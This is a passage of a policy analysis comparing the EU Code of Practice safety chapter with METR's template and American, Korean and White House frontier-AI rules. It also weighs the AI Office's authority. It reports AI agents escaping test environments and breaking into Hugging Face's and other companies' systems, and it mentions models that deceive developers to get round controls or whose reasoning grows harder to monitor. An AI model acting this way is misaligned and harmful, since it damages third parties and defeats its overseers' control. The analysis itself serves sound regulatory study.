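- **Chemical and biological weapons.** The model gives non-experts enough guidance to make it significantly more likely that they could build or use a weapon that kills more than 100 people. Because this is hard to test directly, METR compares new models with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Their developers had decided, as a precaution, that these models might have reached a similar threshold.
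- **AI research.** The model can complete, half of the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or it more than doubles the speed of human researchers.

METR defines a further tier by its outcomes, covering models that could sabotage the developer's own security or safety research. For harmful manipulation, it lists possible safeguards but leaves the tier blank. OpenAI, which published its own compliance document nine months later, also had no public tier for manipulation. This suggests that even specialists found it hard to design the measurement the chapter calls for.

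METR left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its weapons tier. It argued that radiological weapons would probably kill relatively few people, and that AI can't solve the main difficulty in making nuclear weapons, which is getting the material. Both arguments are reasonable, but the chapter requires signatories to address these weapons too. A company that copied this part unchanged might not comply, and METR warns that the template may not fully adhere to the Code.

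The template's changelog also records how the Code changed. METR based the first version, from April 2025, on the Code's third draft. When METR updated the template to match the final text, it removed red-teaming, references to named cybersecurity standards and a requirement to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance. It also reduced what the company would tell the public. It added a duty to consider overall risk and an exemption from security measures for models weaker than one that anyone can download.

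These changes can help show which version of the Code a foreign text borrowed from. A text that made companies set their acceptance criteria in advance could have followed the third draft, while one with the open-weight exemption more likely followed the final version.

### From a European template to a joint one

METR's next version, from November 2025, also covers California's SB 53. A colour code shows whether each passage comes from the Code, the Californian law or neither. In the list of incident deadlines, for example, METR put California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life above the chapter's two-day deadline for damage to infrastructure. It also added a Californian category, absent from the chapter's list of deadlines, for a model that deceives its developer to get round controls.

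The August version followed the chapter and committed the company to publishing only summaries. In November, METR replaced this with a commitment to publish the framework and model reports themselves, subject to redactions, and cited SB 53. The company would still send the AI Office an unredacted framework.

Even where the template covers the same subjects as the chapter, it also draws on other sources. For the promise of an independent review, METR cites Measure 8.1 together with Anthropic's policy and SaferAI's rating criteria. The template's stated secondary source, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes what companies had already written. It found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine company policies and protection for model parameters in 11. The Code in turn influenced that study, since METR (2025) added references to the Code when it updated the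 study in December.

METR wrote the template to help companies that have to comply with the law. In the November version, it writes that it does not believe the template is state of the art or reduces risks to acceptable levels, and that the template is not what it would recommend "absent regulatory requirements". The template therefore shows that the Code matters to American specialists because of its legal role, but gives little evidence of whether they would have chosen the Code's rules on their merits.

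### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using the same "core regulatory template". The table compares the three laws with the safety chapter.

| | Safety chapter | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with a systemic-risk model, presumed above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26; more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Closely follows California and New York |
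| Framework | Unredacted copy for the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Published, with redactions allowed | Published, with redactions allowed | Public disclosure of safety practices |
| First incident report | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
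| Outside checks | External evaluators before release, with two exceptions | Company describes its use of third parties | Company describes its use of third parties | Annual independent audit |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

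The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a higher compute threshold than the EU does, so a model can be classed as having systemic risk in the EU without being a "frontier model" in California. A start-up that trained a model above California's threshold would have to publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but it would not need a framework until its revenue passed $500 million a year. The EU has no such revenue exemption, though the AI Office offers smaller companies support.

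The state laws also cover fewer risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and California's law define "catastrophic risk" in the same words. The definition covers cases where a model materially contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

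The American definition omits harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the chapter. It also defines cyber risk more narrowly than the chapter, which includes models that help people carry out attacks. An attack in which a hacker directed a model step by step would fall outside this part of the American definition, because the hacker would be providing human oversight.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models, outside assessment and internal governance. The chapter covers nearly all of them. But California requires a company only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a company could probably satisfy the item on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses outside assessors. SB 53 has no equivalent of the chapter's rule that a signatory may proceed only if it has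 found the risks acceptable. If a company makes that promise in its own framework, however, California can fine it for breaking it.

New York and California require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects, but New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" them. New York regulators could use that wording to demand more than California does, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical.

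*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts the state's public reports on new models with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators. Anyone can read the California reports, but companies may have removed trade secrets from them. The EU's AI Office receives much more information, and the public depends on it to act on that information.

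California and New York are clearer than the EU about models that companies keep in-house. Large developers must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In California a company can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it.

**Incidents.** The states require reports on far fewer events than the chapter does, though New York's 72-hour deadline looks stricter than most of the chapter's. (Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the same deadline for Illinois.) Larkfield, the invented company in the earlier example, had five days to tell the AI Office that criminals had used its model in a serious breach of a hospital's computer system. If nobody died and the damage stayed below $1 billion, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report in California or New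 York, even if its model were large enough for those laws to apply.

Under the chapter, a company must also report the theft of a model within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. In California and New York, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

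This is stricter than the chapter in one way, because the chapter relies on internal audit for assurance, with outside help where appropriate. But checking compliance is different from the work of the chapter's external evaluators, who test the model before release, because a company could follow its framework perfectly and still have weak tests.

The states' fines are small by European standards. A company with a global turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under the AI Act. In California, the same company could be fined up to $1 million for each violation.

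### Looking for the Code in the American texts

All three laws came late enough to have borrowed from the Code or its drafts. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) records that a lawmaker proposed the bill on 7 January 2025, when two drafts of the Code were public, and that California enacted it on 29 September. New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act in June 2025, as Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. All three drafts of the Code were public by then, and the final version followed a month later.

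In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature credits the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and the governor's report on frontier AI policy, and refers to testimony at its own hearings. It also says that major developers had already established the "creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice". It wanted to make this practice mandatory because some companies were not reporting enough. The findings do not mention the Code or the EU.

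European ideas could still have reached the bill indirectly, since the working group's members could read the Code's public drafts. A citation of the Code in their report would be evidence that they knew of it, but a citation of it as the source for a particular rule would be much stronger evidence of influence.

Industry practice is enough to explain most of what the chapter and SB 53 share. Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025, according to METR, so California's lawmakers could have taken the framework duty from the same material the Code's drafters used.

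An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, explains several of the remaining similarities. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, more than six weeks before the first draft of the Code. The bill already had the threshold of 10^26 operations, a written "safety and security protocol", a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a yearly outside audit. The threshold went into SB 53, and the 72-hour deadline went into New York's and Illinois's laws. Illinois's audit therefore had an American precedent older than any draft of the Code. Another Illinois bill, Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also provided for third-party audits of large developers.

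The history of the RAISE Act is the best evidence against European influence. The original version resembled the chapter more than the final one does. It required a safety and security protocol and let the state's attorney general see the unredacted text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IAPP's *Hochul Enacts New York's AI Safety and Transparency Bill* adds that it would have required companies to conduct annual safety reviews and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones.

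Ha reported that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied against it. She signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version is closer to California's law. Companies may redact what they publish but must keep the full text for five years, and the maximum fine is a tenth of the original.

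New York's lawmakers therefore had access to the final Code for months, but they moved towards another American law. The industry pressed for weaker rules, whereas Bradford's de jure Brussels effect predicts that companies would ask New York to match the stricter European ones.

New York and Illinois copied some of their text directly from California's law. New York's findings repeat California's sentence about industry best practice almost word for word, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* opens its definition of catastrophic risk in California's exact words. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as modelled largely on the other two. The California and New York laws contain no comparable passage from the Code. Neither has the Code's four incident deadlines, its forecasts of the next tier, its four named responsibilities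 or its limit on withholding evaluators' findings.

California and New York could also have treated compliance with the Code as compliance with their own rules, but they did not. Both laws allow a state office to accept incident reports that a company makes under an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but not reports made to the AI Office. A company that has reported an incident to the AI Office may therefore have to report it again in both states.

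The Code could be relevant to SB 53 through one clause, which requires a large developer to explain how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. METR quotes this clause beside its statement that the template aims to meet both the Code and SB 53, apparently because it thinks following the Code can help developers meet this requirement. If Californian regulators agreed, the chapter could affect how companies comply with SB 53, even though the law doesn't mention it.

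For companies that operate in both places, the state laws remain a rival explanation for any change that they made after September 2025.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, a week after the second draft of the Code came out. The act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to have a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

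South Korea's assembly voted a week after the second draft of the Code appeared, too soon for that draft to have had much effect, and the first draft was only six weeks old. The EU's AI Act is a more plausible influence, because it had been law since that summer and contains similar duties in Article 55. South Korea had also co-hosted the Seoul summit and had its own reasons to turn the companies' promises into law. The government set the threshold later, by decree, when the final Code was available, and chose California's figure of 10^26 operations rather than the EU's.

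### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

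Each of the three elements has some counterpart in the chapter:

| White House accord | Safety chapter |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Processes for assessing and limiting risk, with named executives who own the risk and others who monitor it |
| External auditor | Assurance by internal audit, with outside help where appropriate; separate external evaluators who test models |
| Board committee | Oversight by a board committee or another suitable independent body |

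The accord appears to set a firmer requirement for the auditor, who must come from outside the company. That would be a real change for OpenAI, Meta and xAI, whose public frameworks have not provided for independent internal audits.

The chapter's governance rules also cover matters that an auditor and a committee can't settle alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) groups Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, with Measure 4.2, on when a company may proceed with a model. If the company has no rule for when to stop, a board committee could receive excellent audit reports and still approve a dangerous model.

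American company law is a likelier source for the accord than the Code. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed on American stock exchanges have needed internal controls over their accounts and an audit committee of the board, and larger ones have needed an outside auditor to check those controls, so any American executive would recognise the arrangement. Less than three months before the accord, Illinois had also required large AI developers to undergo outside audits, and Dario Amodei had called for third-party evaluators earlier in September. The chapter could also have influenced the accord, but all three elements can be explained without it.

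OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed both the accord and the chapter, and none of the accord's three elements would stop them from carrying out the chapter's measures. An outside auditor would need a standard to audit against, and the obvious choice is the company's own framework. At OpenAI and xAI, that could include documents written partly to satisfy the Code, so an American auditor could end up checking commitments the companies made for the AI Office.

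Meta and Nvidia have not signed the Code, but they can now point to the accord's commitment on auditing and board oversight, which no European regulator enforces. If they offered the accord to the AI Office as proof of good governance, the Office would have to decide how much weight a voluntary promise to an American president carries under Article 55.

The accord could also become a political alternative to binding rules. According to IAPP, an earlier White House executive order sought to limit the effect of state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. The administration could now argue that companies that police themselves don't need state or European supervision. The accord doesn't change the companies' duties under the AI Act or California's SB 53. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, but a voluntary accord is not a federal law.

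## Who decides what the chapter's wording means

xAI credits the safety chapter for its terminology, and METR's template repeats much of the chapter's text. One could conclude that European institutions now have technical authority over AI safety, meaning that developers accept their judgement about what safe practice is. But a company can adopt a phrase such as "state of the art" without accepting anyone else's view of which tests deserve the description.

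### The argument from adoption

The chairs and vice-chairs called the chapter the best framework of its kind and a possible starting point for global standards. SaferAI founder Siméon Campos made a fuller case in his August 2025 talk *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025), whose subtitle describes the Code as moving "towards a global standard".

Campos's main argument concerns the phrase "state of the art", whose meaning he expected the AI Office to update from time to time so that the requirements would keep up with research. Previously, a researcher with a better way of testing models had to persuade a laboratory to use it. Under the Code, the researcher could send the method to the AI Office, which might ask companies to adopt it within 8 to 12 months. If that happened regularly, the Office would decide what counts as good practice for the whole industry.

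Campos also reported that company representatives gave the Code much higher priority than the Seoul commitments. He attributed this to the companies' interest in selling to Europe, which is a reason to obey the EU but not necessarily to trust its technical judgement. He doubted that the EU alone could make the worst companies manage risk well, but thought the prospects would improve if other major countries enforced similar rules.

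Campos's organisation, SaferAI, stands to gain from the route he described, since it works on risk modelling and risk estimation, both of which he named as promising subjects for that route. His rough guess that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026 looks optimistic, at least judging by public documents. For example, xAI's framework still defined no risk tiers in June 2026.

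### The reply

One could object that the EU compiled practices that companies and researchers had already developed, hired outside experts to write them down, and let the providers set the main thresholds. Campos himself attributes the quality of the text to its nine expert drafters, and his praise for them is little evidence of the Commission's own expertise.

Measure 8.1, on responsibility for risk, is a good example. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) had applied a risk management model from other industries to AI companies almost two years before the drafting began. The paper gives ultimate responsibility for risk to the executives in charge of product development and lower levels of responsibility to operational managers, "often in a cascading responsibility structure". Measure 8.1 gives ownership of risk to similar executives and managers and uses the phrase "a cascading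 responsibility structure". The phrase didn't originate with the Commission, though the drafters may have taken it from either this paper or older writing on risk management.

The reply is right about where the text came from, but that doesn't settle who has technical authority. Medicines regulators rely on trials that companies pay for and on statistical methods that academics invented. These regulators still have technical authority because they can examine a trial and decide, for reasons other specialists respect, that it doesn't show that a drug is safe.

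Authority to convene companies is different from authority to compel them or to judge technical evidence. In the case of Larkfield, the invented company whose model broke into 9 of 20 test networks, the AI Office would be convening if it brought Larkfield and its competitors together to agree on a common cyber test. It would be compelling if it demanded Larkfield's results or restricted the model. To judge the evidence, it would have to examine the test itself and decide, for example, that the 20 networks were too easy. It would have technical authority if Larkfield's engineers and foreign regulators accepted that finding because it was sound, and not just because the Commission could impose a fine.

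### The Signatory Taskforce

Signatories of the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the Taskforce's purpose is "to facilitate a coherent application of the Code". The Commission publishes the Taskforce's rules of procedure and member list in a handbook called the Vademecum.

The Taskforce is strong evidence that a European regulator has the authority to convene competing companies. They need somewhere to agree on what vague terms require, and they accepted the regulator as chair. But the Taskforce also lets companies help interpret the rules that apply to them, and they could agree on a consistent but undemanding reading if they all prefer one. Meta and the major Chinese developers, which have not signed the Code, have no obvious place in the Taskforce, although the AI Act also binds them when they sell in Europe.

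The chapter gives the AI Office a stronger position than a chair would normally have. According to the recitals, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories agree to interpret the chapter "in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act". They also agree to read every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. If Larkfield disagreed with the Office about a point in a measure that the Office's guidance covered, Larkfield would already have promised to follow that guidance. But the Office can't use guidance to rewrite the Act, and the EU's courts have the final say on what the Act means.

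### The report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office issued a report on Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The catalogue entry names no individuals and lists the author as DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office. EU departments often publish outside researchers' work under their own name, so the entry doesn't show whether officials did the analysis.

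The report addresses how companies should interpret the commitment and what they should do first. It follows the usual method for interpreting EU law, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related laws, and then the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles of proportionality, under which a rule shouldn't impose a greater burden than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which favors a reading that gives the rule practical effect.

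These methods can lead to different answers. Suppose Larkfield's head of research is also the executive who monitors risk. Measure 8.1 bars one executive from doing both jobs, but only as part of a model arrangement; a company that follows it is presumed to have met the measure. On a literal reading, Larkfield could choose another arrangement and argue that it suits the company. A lawyer who looked at the measure's purpose would find this hard to accept, because the head of research would be checking risks that their own department creates.

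The report then relates the measures to best practices in other safety-critical industries and makes practical recommendations, including priorities for each of the commitment's three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

A company in California or Shenzhen could use the checklist as easily as one in Paris, and might do so because it is clear and free. That influence wouldn't depend on fines. But Commitment 8 is the part of the chapter that lawyers need the least knowledge of AI to interpret, and the report's benchmarks come from other industries. A report on Measure 4.1 would be a better test of technical authority, because it would have to explain when a tier is set too high, which legal interpretation alone can't settle.

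The report's status is also uncertain. It is framed as an answer to a research question, and the only guidance signatories have promised to follow is the AI Office's. A company that rejected an item on the checklist could say it had broken no promise.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives it as 29 August. Mätzler represents model providers, so he may have seen the requests himself.

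Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the Office. In October, The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* put the total at over 30. Most of the early requests therefore seem to have been about copyright and transparency, where the Office can see that a document is missing, while safety questions require much more technical judgement.

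The requests were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. The Commission can also take the stronger step of requesting information by formal decision. According to Mondaq, companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, though the Commission can fine them for misleading answers. Mondaq's account is less clear on whether the same applies to requests about models. The companies replied. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in November that the Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

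Virkkunen also told ECO that using external experts to test very capable models "is an obligation of the AI Act" (in translation). That requirement appears in the safety chapter, not in Article 55. If the AI Office takes the same view, the chapter will help determine what Article 55 requires, even for companies that refused to sign. But she was speaking to four journalists, and the Office might defend a narrower position in court.

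### The Office's capacity to check the answers

The chairs warned in 2025 that the AI Office was too small. They recommended 200 staff to implement the Act, including 100 in the Office's AI safety unit, and noted that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow the latest AI research. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 people, but The New Indian Express put its total staff at about 125 in October.

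The Office can also turn to outside specialists. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, so one of the people who led the drafting of the chapter now advises on its enforcement. Regulators commonly rely on outside experts, but they need to be able to understand the advice and act on it.

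*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Office was giving other EU bodies an overview of technical developments, including model capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. This suggests that the Office now has someone who follows the field, which the chairs had said it lacked.

Access to the models is a harder problem. The Act allows the Commission to run its own evaluations, but The New Indian Express reported that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Without access to a model, an authority has to rely on the developer's results.

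### The Hugging Face intrusion and Commitment 9

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the chapter's reporting rules. On 9 July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. OpenAI's models then broke into Hugging Face's live systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

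Under Measure 9.3, OpenAI had five days to report the attack after learning of its models' involvement. It informed the Commission before the incident became public, according to the officials quoted by The Indian Express. On 9 November, ECO asked Virkkunen whether OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this kind, and she said they had. OpenAI therefore probably reported the attack. Virkkunen referred to the Act, not Commitment 9, and gave no date for any report, so her answer doesn't show whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

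Virkkunen said that even with the reports, the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which had taken place in Europe and which models were involved.

Measure 9.2 already requires the initial report of a serious incident to identify the victims and the model, as far as the company knows. The November questions therefore suggest that some reports were incomplete or that the companies had not reported every incident. The companies may still have acted in good faith. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, and a company might reasonably have decided that some incidents were not serious enough to report.

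It is less certain when the Office first asked about the attack. Press reports in October, following Euronews, said the Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because their voluntary disclosures were insufficient. But Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes Virkkunen describing questions about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August requests. Her account to ECO suggests specific questions about the incidents came only in November, about four months after the attack.

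The Commission also had to decide whether the Act applied at all. OpenAI's promise as a signatory covered incidents during development, but the Act generally excludes testing before release. Four members of the European Parliament argued that this left Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier disagreed, saying the Act applied from the testing phase if a provider lost control of a model in a way that affected the EU's internal market. Another official, quoted by Punto Informatico, gave Hugging Face as an example.

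The Commission's reading is sensible policy, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it is open to legal challenge, and Punto Informatico expects it could lead to the first court cases against AI companies. The Commission is claiming power over a category of incident, not making a technical finding, and it could win that argument without being able to explain why OpenAI's test environment failed.

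The problem extends to Google, which disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code. Signing it didn't prevent the incidents, but it did give the AI Office clearer grounds for asking what had happened.

### Criticism of the definitions

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (November 2026), Martino Lena argued that the Office was enforcing "definitions it has little power over". On her account, developers still decide what makes a model safe, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. They often present these choices as technical when they involve judgements about which risks are worth taking.

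Two of her examples come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra:

- **Refusals during tests.** When Astra refused a dangerous task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming that the model could have done the task. This reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability but may overstate what the model can do.
- **Monitoring.** OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway and relied mainly on the model's alignment, its tendency to behave as OpenAI intends.

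In her third example, Anthropic didn't give the UK AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

Martino Lena concedes that all these decisions may be defensible. She objects that the Code doesn't require companies to identify them as choices, which makes them hard for outsiders to challenge.

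This understates what the chapter requires. Under Measure 7.3, the model report has to explain how the company scored its tests, which would include how it treated refusals. Measure 7.4 requires a company to explain its choice of external evaluator. Under Measure 7.5, a company should tell the Office if, for example, a model's reasoning becomes harder for people to read. Uuk writes that the Commission's November questions also covered reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

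Her criticism is more convincing on what happens after the disclosure. The chapter doesn't specify how much loss of monitoring is too much, so OpenAI could describe the problem fully and still decide by its own criteria that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Office can reject that decision, but it would have to justify a different standard, which it has not yet published.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy, owned by the regulator, of the points in a model's development where companies make such choices. Companies would have to place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principle behind it. The Office could then compare companies, notice which ones regularly differed from the rest and ask why. She wants the next version of the Code to include this, and the Code is due for review by mid-2027.

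Under the taxonomy, the Office would control the categories and companies would supply the answers. That is realistic for a small regulator in a fast-moving field. But comparing the answers has limits, because a company that differs from its competitors may be the only careful one, and every company could make the same mistake. The Office would still need specialists who could judge whether an answer is sound.

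### Putting European teams inside laboratories

Hungary has proposed giving the EU much more direct access. In an informal paper in October 2026, it suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would take part while companies develop and test their models. The Hungarian minister Zoltán Tanács explained in 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) that the team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop work on a dangerous model. According to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, Hungary also wanted security-vetted independent evaluators and a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model.

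Under the safety chapter, companies don't need the AI Office's approval even to release a model, but Hungary's team could overrule a company before its model was finished. The team would see failed tests and internal disagreements that might never appear in a model report, which would make it much easier for the EU to develop its own technical judgement.

The obstacles are mostly legal and political. The power to stop work on an unreleased model would probably require a new law or the companies' consent. Most of the leading laboratories are in the United States, and the delay over Mythos suggests that the US government might not admit European officials to them. Tanács called for an international agreement and said that voluntary promises by companies were not enough. He also pointed out that Amodei had recently made similar proposals, so the idea of placing outside experts inside laboratories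 is not unique to the EU.

Even with full access, the team would need to know at what level of risk to intervene. Martino Lena similarly describes access as necessary but only a first step.

Others in Europe have asked for the same kind of capacity. Finland and Estonia called for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models, Calea Europeană reported. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, written by the EU's own scientific and ethics advisers, says that Europe must expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that develop it. According to Uuk, several civil-society groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the means to verify what companies declare about their models. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. All these appeals suggest that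 those making them doubt the AI Office can already check the companies' claims.

### Which kind of authority the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the Commission's authority to convene. It got competing companies, independent experts and foreign observers to work on one text, and signatories now discuss how to apply that text in a group chaired by the AI Office.

The Commission has the power to compel companies but has made little use of it. Companies have answered questions from the Commission that they might have ignored if it could not fine them. By early December 2026, however, it had not announced any fine or restriction on a model under these rules.

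There is much less evidence that the AI Office can assess a developer's test and reach a conclusion that specialists elsewhere would accept. The report on Commitment 8 shows skill in legal interpretation, and the questions about monitoring show that officials know what to ask, but neither shows that they can judge technical evidence.

METR and xAI both had legal reasons to use the chapter's wording, so their use of it doesn't show what they thought of the Commission's expertise.

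The AI Office's legal authority could still lead to technical authority. The chairs pointed out that the Office would receive unique information about how companies manage risk, and urged it to use this knowledge internationally. A regulator that reads unredacted reports from several competing developers could eventually know more about the quality of their tests than any one of them does. The Office would clearly demonstrate technical authority if it published a finding that a particular test or risk tier was not state of the art, with reasons good enough to persuade a developer or regulator outside the reach of EU law to adopt the same standard.
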